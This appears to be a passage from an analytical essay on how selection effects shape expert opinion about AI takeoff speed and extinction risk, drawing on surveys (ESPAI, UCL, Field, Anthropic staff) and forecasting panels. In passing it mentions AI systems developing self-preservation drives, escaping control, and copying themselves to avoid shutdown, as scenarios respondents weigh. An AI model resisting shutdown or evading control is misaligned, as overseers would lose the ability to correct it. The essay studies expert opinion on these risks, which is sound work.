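The odds formula for entry into a field also applies to survey replies, where the entry ratio is how many times likelier believers are to answer than doubters. If researchers who give the intelligence explosion argument at least an even chance were 1.5 times as likely to answer as the rest, the survey's 53% would correspond to 43% of all the researchers AI Impacts contacted. If they were twice as likely to answer, it would correspond to 36%. The same ratios would reduce the share of researchers who put at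 least 10% on an extremely bad outcome from 38% to 29% or 23%.

Much of Grace's reply is about when people dropped out. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 15,189 never opened the survey, 492 opened it without answering anything, and 2,778 answered. The 15,189 can't have objected to the questions unless they knew them from earlier rounds. Those who opened the survey could see only three pages before they had to answer something, and only the third page mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. If many researchers found the questions objectionable, more of them should have quit after seeing them.

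This part of the reply is strong for 2023 but weaker for 2022, when only 73% of respondents finished the survey. People abandon surveys for many reasons, but by Grace's own test there is more reason to doubt the 2022 results and comparisons between the two years.

People could still have guessed the survey's slant from its organisers, because the invitation named some of them and linked to earlier rounds. In 2022 Grace tried different combinations of logos, including those of AI Impacts and MIRI, and saw no systematic difference in response rates, though she cautions that this was not a careful experiment.

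Grace accepts that AI safety researchers were probably more likely to take part, but notes that only 10.3% of respondents said the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. Safety researchers could hardly outnumber this group. Even if everyone in it believed the intelligence explosion argument, removing them would reduce the share of believers only from 53% to 48%.

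Respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought gave the same median probability of extinction, 5%, as the whole sample. People who have thought little about a subject are unlikely to answer a survey in order to campaign about it, so Grace's argument that campaigners did not produce the 5% median is convincing.

The team also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as researchers in general. Mitchell was right that senior people answered less often, but their opinions on risk were similar to everyone else's. Of respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more, compared with 58% of all respondents. People in Asia also answered less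 often, and respondents who had studied there gave a median extinction risk of 10%, twice the figure for Europe and North America. A sample balanced by region would therefore have shown more concern.

Comparing the citations and employers of respondents and non-respondents does not show what the 85% who never answered believe about takeoff. It can only detect bias that is correlated with either. If two researchers have identical careers but the one who finds takeoff silly deletes the survey email, the comparison will not detect the resulting bias.

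Looking only at respondents who had thought little about the subject doesn't eliminate selection bias. It excludes the enthusiasts, but the sample still lacks the uninterested people who ignored the invitation. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who declined to take part for their reasons. Only twelve out of tens of thousands replied, and two of them gave reasons related to their opinions, saying they didn't want to help the case for slowing AI down or to draw attention to long-term risks at the expense of present ones.

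The median may also fail to reveal a noticeably skewed sample, because so many researchers answer 5% that it could stay there anyway. The share who answer 10% or more would change. Another team's 2019 survey, cited by Grace and colleagues, suggests how large the uncertainty might be. It asked authors at NeurIPS and ICML a similar question about extremely bad outcomes and had a response rate of 20%. Its median was 2%, compared with 5% in the ESPAI rounds before and after it. The gap could come from timing or procedure as well as from who answered.

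Grace's defence also works better for questions about extinction than for questions about takeoff. The invitation did not reveal that the survey would ask about extinction, but it did say that the subject was the future of AI progress. People who expect AI to transform the world within a few years have more reason to find that subject interesting than people who expect steady, ordinary progress. A stronger test would be to offer some people much more than $50, as Grace suggests, and see whether the extra respondents hold different views.

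### Thinking more and worrying more

ESPAI respondents also reported how much they had thought about smarter-than-human machines, a rough measure of whether they had studied the question. The median estimate of extinction risk was 9% among those who had thought about it a lot or a great deal, and 5% among those who had thought about it little or very little.

Grace and colleagues warn against attributing this gap to study. Thinking about a topic presumably improves predictions about it, but people may also think about AI's dangers because they are already worried. Study would nearly double a researcher's estimate if learning explained the whole gap, and would have no effect on average if selection explained it all. Many mixtures of the two could also explain the gap.

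The paper's preprint contains a more dramatic comparison that is probably wrong. In one table, 71% of respondents who had thought more and 34% of those who had thought less gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10%. Another table gives both groups a median of 5% for the same outcome. The tables can't both be right, because if 71% of a group answered above 10%, its median must also be above 10%.

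The 71% is also hard to reconcile with the results for the whole sample. If both percentages are right, about 1,000 people in these groups gave more than 10%. But only about 1,030 of all 2,704 respondents gave 10% or more, so fewer than 30 of the roughly 970 who had given the matter a moderate amount of thought could have done so.

The most likely explanation is that two numbers were swapped. The same column of the first table lists 41% of those who had thought more as putting over 10% on an extremely *good* outcome. Exchanging the 41% and the 71% would remove most of the conflict and shrink the gap in concern to 41% versus 34%. The journal version, published in October 2025, still reports that people who had thought more gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes, which would be true either way. The medians of 9% and 5% are safer to quote.

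The preprint does not compare the views on takeoff of respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines with those of respondents who had thought little about them. AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, so anyone could make this comparison, but the groups would be small. If the 299 people who judged the intelligence explosion argument resembled the whole sample, about 120 of them had thought a lot about such machines and about 70 had thought little. With groups that small, the shares who believed the argument would have to differ by about 15 percentage points to stand out from chance.

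### A larger survey with different questions

A larger survey, run by a team at University College London in the summer of 2024, gave a very different picture of the field. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to an online archive, and analysed 4,260 replies. They did not pay respondents, and they asked what one thing worried people most about AI rather than asking for probabilities.

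Only 3% of respondents named existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets in the media and in AI safety. They also criticise ESPAI for treating researchers as experts who can predict the future, which they think hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are.

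The two surveys conflict less than this suggests. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. ESPAI respondents showed similar priorities when asked about eleven possible problems over the next thirty years. False information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Ananya Karanam, who sorted the answers for the London team, adds that the 3% figure is incomplete, because a larger group worried about keeping advanced AI under control.

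Like ESPAI, the London survey is subject to selection effects. Its 4,260 replies came from 4.3% of the people invited. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey, including more than 2,000 who didn't finish. They acknowledge that people interested in answering such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative. The survey could also have attracted different people than ESPAI did, since its focus on responsibility and public concerns may appeal to researchers who care about AI's present effects on society.

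The paper reports no question about takeoff, so it can't confirm or contradict ESPAI's results on that subject. When asked whether AGI was inevitable, 51% of the AI researchers surveyed agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. Those who agreed were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%) and much less likely to name hype (2% against 10%). Researchers' views on whether AGI will come are therefore related to their views on which of its problems matter, and ESPAI's takeoff questions miss part of that disagreement because they assume HLMI will exist.

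### Who goes into machine learning

Even if every researcher had answered, the results could still reflect who goes into machine learning and who leaves it. The loss of believers to AI safety can't have had much effect, because machine learning is so large. If the field had 20,000 active authors, 53% of them believers, and 1,000 believers left for AI safety, the share of believers in machine learning would fall only to 50.5%. Many of those who move to AI safety can also still be surveyed, because they continue to publish at the same conferences. The ESPAI respondents who agreed to be named include Yoshua Bengio and Dan Hendrycks, both of whom have warned publicly about the risk of extinction.

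Researchers' silence about their views could have a larger effect on what the public hears. In the 2023 survey, 55% of those asked thought that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. A researcher who believes in fast takeoff might well say nothing among colleagues who think that way. An anonymous survey should be much less affected. 53% of respondents gave the intelligence explosion argument at least an even chance of being right, which suggests that belief in it is more common in the field than public scepticism would imply.

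People who expect rapid progress tend to join the field, which should leave it with a higher proportion of them than the population it draws from. But people who think advanced AI would be dangerous have a reason to stay out or work on safety instead, which should have the opposite effect. Neither survey's paper reports why respondents chose machine learning, so the net effect is unknown. A large minority of respondents don't consider AGI inevitable, so the field still includes sceptics.

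Careers in machine learning also favor research on existing systems, because researchers advance by publishing at conferences like those in the ESPAI sample, and such papers are harder to write about the possible effects of systems that don't exist yet. Answers to ESPAI's questions on a related problem suggest that researchers can take an issue seriously without wanting to work on it. Respondents read a summary by the computer scientist Stuart Russell of the danger that an advanced AI would do exactly what people asked for rather than what they wanted. Of those who answered, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But only 31% thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, and 30% thought it less valuable. More than half also thought it harder than other problems, which would discourage anyone who needs results soon. Researchers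 may be similarly reluctant to work on takeoff, which would leave most of the field with opinions on it that they have had little professional reason to examine.

Researchers' views also vary somewhat with where they work. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI's risks. In ESPAI, industry researchers gave slightly higher probabilities of extremely good outcomes than academics did, but the median probability of extremely bad outcomes was 5% for both groups. Optimists may be more willing to join companies, or working in a company may make people optimistic. Either way, industry researchers' low response rate means ESPAI slightly underrepresents their optimism.

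The pattern is clearer for time in the field. Among all ESPAI respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The share was 54% among those with five or more years in their current field, 51% among those with ten or more, and 48% among those with twenty or more. Experienced researchers may have learned to distrust dramatic predictions, or their more worried colleagues may have left. Or they may have been less worried from the start because they entered the field before AI risk became a common topic.

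## Who works on AI safety, and which doubters have written at length

AI safety is a far smaller field than machine learning, and few people enter it by accident, so selection could shape its researchers' opinions much more strongly than in machine learning. If so, we would expect safety researchers to disagree with other AI researchers about the premises of AI safety. We would also expect people who reject those premises to know little about the field and seldom write about it.

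### Familiarity and concern

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI specialists about what they believed and how well they knew the safety literature. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field invited 1,090 people, and about 10% took part. Most of those invited had published at the NeurIPS conference. The others were around 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and the safety researchers on a Cambridge fellowship, which also funded the survey.

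The answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a misbehaving system, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. The other group saw advanced AI as an agent that might escape control, and expected drives such as self-preservation to emerge without anyone intending them.

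Safety researchers answered very differently from everyone else. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they averaged 1.57 on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics averaged 3.27 and industry researchers 3.57. But every average listed for safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, so there were probably only seven of them. The gap also doesn't show whether they held these opinions before they began safety research or formed them later.

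Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from the safety literature. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced systems with very different goals would pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. Only 21% knew the idea well or fairly well. The paper's abstract mistakenly says that 21% had heard of it. In the detailed results, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, so 37% knew at least a little about it.

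The least concerned people were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Among those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. The overall relationship is weak, however. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

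Much of that correlation could come from the safety researchers, who know the vocabulary from their work. If they made up 8% of respondents and scored two points higher than everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale, their opinions alone would produce a correlation of about −0.16 (assuming familiarity scores had a standard deviation of 1.3). In that case, knowledge of the safety literature might have little connection with concern among other machine-learning researchers.

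Field suggests that some researchers are unconcerned because they have never met the arguments and so have had no chance to be persuaded. But the causation could equally run the other way, since someone who considers catastrophe remote has little reason to learn the vocabulary of people who study it. A third trait could also cause both. The paper cites machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt's contrast between an engineering approach, which starts from problems in existing systems, and a philosophical approach, which uses thought experiments about very advanced ones. A person with no patience for thought experiments would neither read the safety literature nor find it convincing.

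Other researchers may be unconcerned because they haven't studied AI safety, in which case studying it would move them towards the field's opinion. But if they haven't studied it because they were already unconcerned, or because of their temperament, they might study it and still not change their minds.

Two of the survey's results suggest that ignorance is not the full explanation. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less than others about standard machine-learning concepts, which a difference in temperament would explain better. Also, 51% expected advanced AI to develop self-preservation drives, although only 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence. Some respondents had evidently reached the idea without learning its name, so testing whether they know the term underestimates what they understand.

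The survey also included a small experiment that bears on the question more directly. Each respondent read one of four randomly assigned passages: Stuart Russell on the danger of misaligned AI, Bill Joy on dangerous technologies in general, Leopold Aschenbrenner on rapid progress towards superintelligence, or an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly after reading, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is weak evidence that ignorance is not the main cause, because only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 for each passage, and reading for less than five minutes is a poor substitute for studying a subject.

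### Opinion inside the field

Surveys of safety researchers have found more disagreement than an outsider might expect. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) lists two such surveys, neither of which asked directly about takeoff speed.

In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, at organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI, and 44 replied. In one, he asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. The median answer was 30%, but individual answers included 2% and 96%. Bensinger warned that people's opinions might have affected whether they replied.

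Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would see more than a 10% risk from a shortage of technical safety research. Among the respondents who came closest to that description, 58% did. So Bensinger, an insider, had overestimated how worried his colleagues were. The written comments suggest a possible reason, since respondents who gave high probabilities tended to write longer explanations. If they also write more in public, the field's published work will express more alarm than its members feel on average.

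The other survey, by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, went to 135 safety and governance researchers in August 2020, and 75 replied. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, the median respondent put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe at about 10%, and answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%.

Most questions asked respondents to assume that such a catastrophe had happened and to judge how likely each of several scenarios was to have caused it. One scenario closely resembled the classic fast takeoff, with a single hostile system quickly becoming able to dominate the world. The median probability for each named scenario was between 10% and 12.5%. The middle half of respondents gave the fast-takeoff scenario between 5% and 20%, so few of them treated it as the obvious cause.

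Sixty-nine percent said they had lowered their estimate for this scenario since their first year in the field. This is the closest these studies come to recording what people believed when they entered. It is consistent with the field first attracting people who believed in a fast takeoff and then making them less confident, in which case selection would have raised the field's estimates and learning would have lowered them.

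The survey's organisers pointed out another possible explanation for the figure. Probabilities of rival scenarios have to add up to 100%, and most of the rivals had become well known only in the previous four years. For example, a researcher might once have put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and attributed 60% of that risk to a fast takeoff. If the same researcher now puts the chance at 20% and attributes 30% of it to a fast takeoff, the share has halved, but the overall chance of a catastrophe caused by a fast takeoff is still 6%. People also misremember what they used to think, and the survey could not reach anyone who had lost confidence and left.

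*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), published by the safety organisation FAR AI, reported on 17 interviews held between March 2023 and February 2024. Four interviewees thought a "hard takeoff" likely, meaning that AI able to do AI research would reach superintelligence within months, days or even hours. One thought it unlikely. Ajeya Cotra expected the transition to take between several months and a couple of years. David Krueger found it highly plausible that the world would go from running normally to having superhuman systems out of control in less than a month, though he thought governments abandoning safeguards under geopolitical pressure could also cause this.

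The four-to-one split covers only five of the seventeen interviewees. Not everyone discussed every topic, and McLean warns that silence does not imply disagreement, so the share who considered a hard takeoff likely could have been anywhere from 24% to 94%. The sample was also unrepresentative in ways that bias the result in different directions. Everyone interviewed already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. But McLean chose people partly for the diversity of their opinions, and nobody from MIRI, where belief in a fast takeoff has been unusually strong, was available.

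### Anthropic's staff

People who work at AI companies are also a selected group, because they chose the work and their employers chose them. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes Anthropic's workforce as a mix of true believers, people hoping to gain from the company's stock-market flotation, and effective altruists, whose movement tries to do as much good as possible and has long treated AI as a leading danger. All three groups have a reason to expect rapid progress, or at least to hope for it.

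*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with the American public. It found that 91% of responding staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, gives the samples as 1,334 staff from all departments and 10,980 adults from an online panel, both questioned in August. Staff could skip a question but could not answer "don't know". The adults had that option, and the researchers excluded the 12% to 21% who chose it on any given question.

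If selection explained the whole gap on Nobel-level discoveries, the odds formula would give an entry ratio of about 16. That probably overstates the role of belief, because the company does not hire from the general public, and engineers and scientists who had never considered working there might also give a figure well above 39%.

The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, so the gap cannot be explained by the public being unaware of current models. They differed in how much use they got from them. Among people who used AI at work, 59% of staff but 26% of US adults said that it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by employees, and that individual employees produced more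 as they adopted new tools. Anyone who spent a year in such an office might come to expect rapid progress, whatever they believed when they joined.

Park notes that Sacher and colleagues also favour experience as an explanation, because staff and the public reasoned similarly about the economy. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and by a similar amount. But this shows only that the two groups share a theory of the labour market, not why one expects so much more from AI. People who had always expected more would give the same answers. Questioning new staff in their first week and again a year later would distinguish experience from selection. In a September repeat of the public survey, the 39% had risen to 44%, which suggests that opinion can change without anyone changing jobs.

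The question about a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 is also about timelines, while the growth forecasts are closer to measuring takeoff speed. The researchers ran each person's answers through Anthropic's economic model. The median staff member's answers implied US growth of 17.1% in 2030, and the median adult's implied 5.4%. At those rates, the economy would double in about four and a half years and thirteen years, respectively. The staff figure is close to the four-year doubling that comes first in Christiano's definition of a *slow* takeoff, so even a workforce with such high expectations may contain many people who do not expect a fast one.

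### Doubters who have written at length

Sempere complained that no community had put as much effort into finding counterarguments as the AI safety community had put into making its own case. That may be true, but several individuals have made the effort, and believers have answered most of them.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued against one version of fast takeoff since a long debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008. Yudkowsky thought that a small project might build a system that improved itself and overtook the rest of the world within weeks or less. Hanson replied that progress usually comes from many small innovations by many organisations, which copy and trade with one another, so no single project would get so far ahead. Yudkowsky answered that fairly modest changes in brain design had separated humans from chimpanzees, and that a system able to redesign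 itself would use each improvement to help make the next. MIRI later published the exchange as a book.

Hanson doubts only the idea that one project would leave everyone else behind. *The Age of Em* (2016), his study of a future economy run by software copies of human brains, suggests that output might double every month or so, which few self-described takeoff sceptics would accept.

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, criticised the classic arguments for AI risk in a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours. Those arguments tended to involve a single system jumping from modest ability to overwhelming power. Garfinkel thought it more likely that AI would improve and spread gradually, giving people a chance to notice and correct problems. By then many safety researchers had turned to scenarios that did not need a sudden jump, including some by Christiano,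 who had published a well-known case for slow takeoff in 2018. Garfinkel was a colleague of these researchers and still wanted more work on AI safety.

The philosopher David Thorstad went further in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, first released as a working paper in 2022. He argued that an intelligence explosion requires growth to accelerate for a long time, and that this faces several obstacles. Good ideas become harder to find. For example, doubling the density of computer chips takes about eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Any step that resists improvement can become a bottleneck, physical resources are limited, and exponential increases in computing power have often brought only steady gains in performance.

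The first of these objections corresponds to β in the earlier equation for software progress, where an explosion requires λ to be larger than β. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson addressed it in a 2025 paper for the research group Forethought, concluding that returns to research on AI software were probably still high enough for progress to accelerate. The estimates by Chan and colleagues support the same conclusion on average, but their ranges include values at which no explosion would happen. Thorstad's objection is therefore still a reason to doubt that an explosion will happen, but it is no longer enough to dismiss the idea.

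Computing power is the bottleneck that has received the closest study. AI research needs experiments as well as researchers, so a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips. How much this matters depends on how easily labour can replace computing power. Let research output be

R = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where *K* is computing power, *L* is research labour, and ρ is higher when one can more easily replace the other. Start with both at 1 and multiply labour by a thousand. If ρ is 0.5, research becomes about 266 times as fast. If ρ is −1, it becomes just under twice as fast, and no amount of extra labour can make it fully twice as fast.

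In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to try to estimate how easily labour can replace computing power. One version of their model implied that it could do so easily, while the other, which allowed for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, implied that it could not. Davidson argued in the same year that abundant researchers could choose better experiments, run more of them at small scale and waste less computing power, so computing power might not become a bottleneck until late in an intelligence explosion.

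Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, proposed a more general alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compared AI to electricity, which took decades to transform industry because factories had to reorganise around it. They expected AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and doubted that "superintelligence" was a useful way to think about its power. Much of this is a case against a fast impact takeoff, but it is weaker against a fast capabilities takeoff, which could happen inside a few companies before the rest of the economy adjusted. Members of the AI Futures Project made a similar point in reply, adding that people had adopted chatbots unusually quickly.

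The two sides later wrote a joint article on where they agreed. Both accepted that AI would not remain a normal technology if a sufficiently strong form of AGI arrived and people deployed it soon. Much of their disagreement was therefore about whether and when such systems would come. This is harder to see when each side writes only for its own readers.

These authors show that some doubters engage in depth, but they are not typical doubters. Garfinkel and Thorstad both worked at Oxford institutes that received money from donors concerned about AI. Hanson and Christiano expect changes that most economists would find extraordinary. This fits a suggestion by members of Sempere's forecasting group that people who find the idea absurd rarely stay to argue against it.

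### Why other doubters stay silent

People who believe in takeoff have a strong reason to study it, because their work might help prevent a disaster. Doubters can at best show that nothing unusual is going to happen, which could stop governments or donors from wasting money. But that is worth doing only if they think believers have enough influence to be worth opposing, so doubters have a reason to wait until the idea becomes popular. Much of the most detailed criticism has indeed appeared since 2022.

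Some doubters also think that engaging does harm. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the AI Impacts survey. He told Scientific American that its questions about extinction were baseless speculation, and that people used such ideas as a "smokescreen" to distract from more urgent problems. Anyone who thinks this way will see a long rebuttal as more publicity for these ideas. Grace replied that at least one survey should find out whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern.

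Concern for reputation can discourage criticism both outside the field and within it. Academics who write seriously about superintelligence may look odd to colleagues who consider it science fiction, even if they conclude that it will not happen. Inside the field, some of McLean's interviewees complained of insularity and too little independent thought, which suggests that dissent may hurt a person's standing there too. Short, public scepticism is much safer and sometimes benefits the sceptic. Narayanan and Kapoor reached a wide audience with their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), most of which is about the failings of existing systems.

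The donors who pay for most independent work on AI risk are also worried about it, and a researcher who concludes that the risk is small gives them less reason to keep funding the work. Some of these donors have tried to correct for this. Open Philanthropy, for example, commissioned outside reviews of a long report on AI risk by Joe Carlsmith, a member of its staff. Garfinkel and Thorstad were among the reviewers, and Carlsmith published replies.

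Donors have also offered prizes. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charity backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its views on AI, but FTX collapsed two months later. Open Philanthropy then ran a smaller contest and awarded $225,000 in 2023. Several winning essays argued for later dates or lower risks than many safety researchers accept, so the prizes did draw out some criticism. But the contest's questions were about when AGI would arrive and whether it would cause a catastrophe, and takeoff speed mattered only as part of an answer. A contest also pays only its winners, so a doubter with no other reason to write has to risk doing weeks of unpaid work to persuade judges from an organisation that is already worried about AI.

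## Panels that pay doubters and believers to study the question

Unlike a contest, a forecasting panel pays everyone who takes part, so it can attract doubters who would never have studied AI's future unpaid. Its organisers can also record what people think before and after they study the question. If doubters are unconvinced only because they haven't heard the arguments, weeks of paid study should change some of their minds. If they stay doubtful, something else must explain their view, such as their assumptions about how the world usually changes or real weaknesses in the arguments.

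Such panels also test the premise that people's initial differences persist after they study the question. The panels that tested this most directly asked about human extinction, not takeoff speed. Someone can expect a fast takeoff to go well or a slow one to end in disaster, so the results apply to takeoff only by analogy.

### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts estimated the long-term dangers from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that there were 169 participants and that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on near-term questions.

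The experts included AI researchers from leading laboratories, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who studied existential risk in general. By the tournament's figures, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many of the experts may therefore have been worried about AI before the tournament began.

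*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the tournament's median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For any AI catastrophe, including extinction, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. The two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years.

Part of the gap came from doubt that AGI would arrive. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction risk when they assumed that AGI or similarly transformative AI would exist by 2070. Four times 0.38% is about 1.5%, half the experts' figure.

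Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side did much to change the other's views in four months of discussion. They would find this puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners, but less so if participants had looked for support for their existing beliefs on questions where they could not be proved wrong for decades. In support of the second explanation, they note that the strongest proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

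Some readers of the results suspected a simpler explanation: many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI, and a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other subjects, was too little time to absorb them. Others thought the tournament had lacked experts who could present those arguments well. The institute designed its next project partly to test these explanations.

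### The adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI for eight weeks. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were subject experts. All 11 had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. The search for them began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

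The organisers paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. The sceptics had extra reading, including a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Most sceptics also attended question sessions with AI risk experts. Everyone had regular video calls with members of the other group, usually with a moderator leading.

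Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years:

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so it isn't clear whether they became more worried as a group. Five of them raised their estimates, four lowered theirs, and one corrected a typing error. Six of the concerned group lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of those six credited the attention that politicians and the public had begun to give AI risk after the release of GPT-4. They might have noticed that attention without joining the project.

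Rosenberg and colleagues consider this moderate evidence that lack of exposure does not explain the disagreement. To check whether the groups understood each other, they also asked everyone to list the best arguments on both sides. Each group's summary of the other's arguments closely matched what the other group had written. However, some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them, and the researchers acknowledge that a deeper understanding might take longer.

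The choice of sceptics weakens this evidence, because all 11 had already been through the tournament and still gave low estimates, while anyone it had persuaded was excluded. Suppose that 100 doubters study a question and 30 change their minds. If organisers recruit only from the other 70 for a second round, and none of them changes their mind, study will appear never to persuade doubters, even though it persuaded 30% of them the first time. Views moved little during the tournament, so the selection is unlikely to have excluded that large a share of doubters here.

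The project shows that some able people can spend 80 hours on the case for AI risk, describe it accurately and still reject it. That counts against the simplest version of the exposure theory, which holds that anyone who studies the subject will come to share the field's opinion. It also supports the premise that study leaves people's initial differences in place.

The groups may have continued to disagree because their more general assumptions differed. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument, while the concerned participants started from what had happened to other species when humans arrived and were more willing to rely on theory. A person could hold either set of assumptions long before hearing about AI, and those assumptions would affect both what career they chose and how they responded to the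 arguments.

Both groups thought AI would very probably exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. They disagreed on a question close to takeoff speed, which was when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The typical sceptic therefore expected centuries to pass between the two events. Some sceptics argued that AI would need physical abilities as well as cognitive ones, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people.

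Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The question most likely to narrow the gap between the two groups was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, learning the answer would have closed only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. A change of mind among their own peers would also have been highly informative for both groups. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because such a change would signal important new evidence. But people who rely on their peers in this way are also influenced by who those peers are, so selection could affect the opinions of even open-minded people.

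### Where forecasters disagree about takeoff

The 2025 pilot by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute was smaller but addressed takeoff more directly. Its 8 experts and 10 superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become about three times faster before 2029. The threshold was a two-year period with as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024.

The pilot measured progress in effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Because benchmarks can't easily compare very weak models with very strong ones, the definition relied on an imaginary panel of experts to judge when two models were equally good.

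The median expert gave a threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. When participants assumed that AI had surpassed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians became 20.5% and 18%, which nearly closed the gap.

Anyone who gives an event an 8% chance overall, but an 18% chance if AI reaches a milestone, can give the milestone at most a 44% chance. The superforecasters' medians therefore fit a person who doubts that AI will soon do month-long research, but who would become about as confident in an acceleration as the experts if it did. The experts' figure hardly changed, either because they already expected the milestone or because they thought other obstacles would matter more. However, people in both groups may have reasoned quite differently from what their medians suggest.

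Even with AI researchers of this quality, the typical participant in both groups put the chance of a threefold acceleration at only about one in five. Some of that doubt may be due to the deadline, which left little time for the acceleration. The groups disagreed again about what would follow a stronger milestone, in which a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. In that case, the pilot's experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

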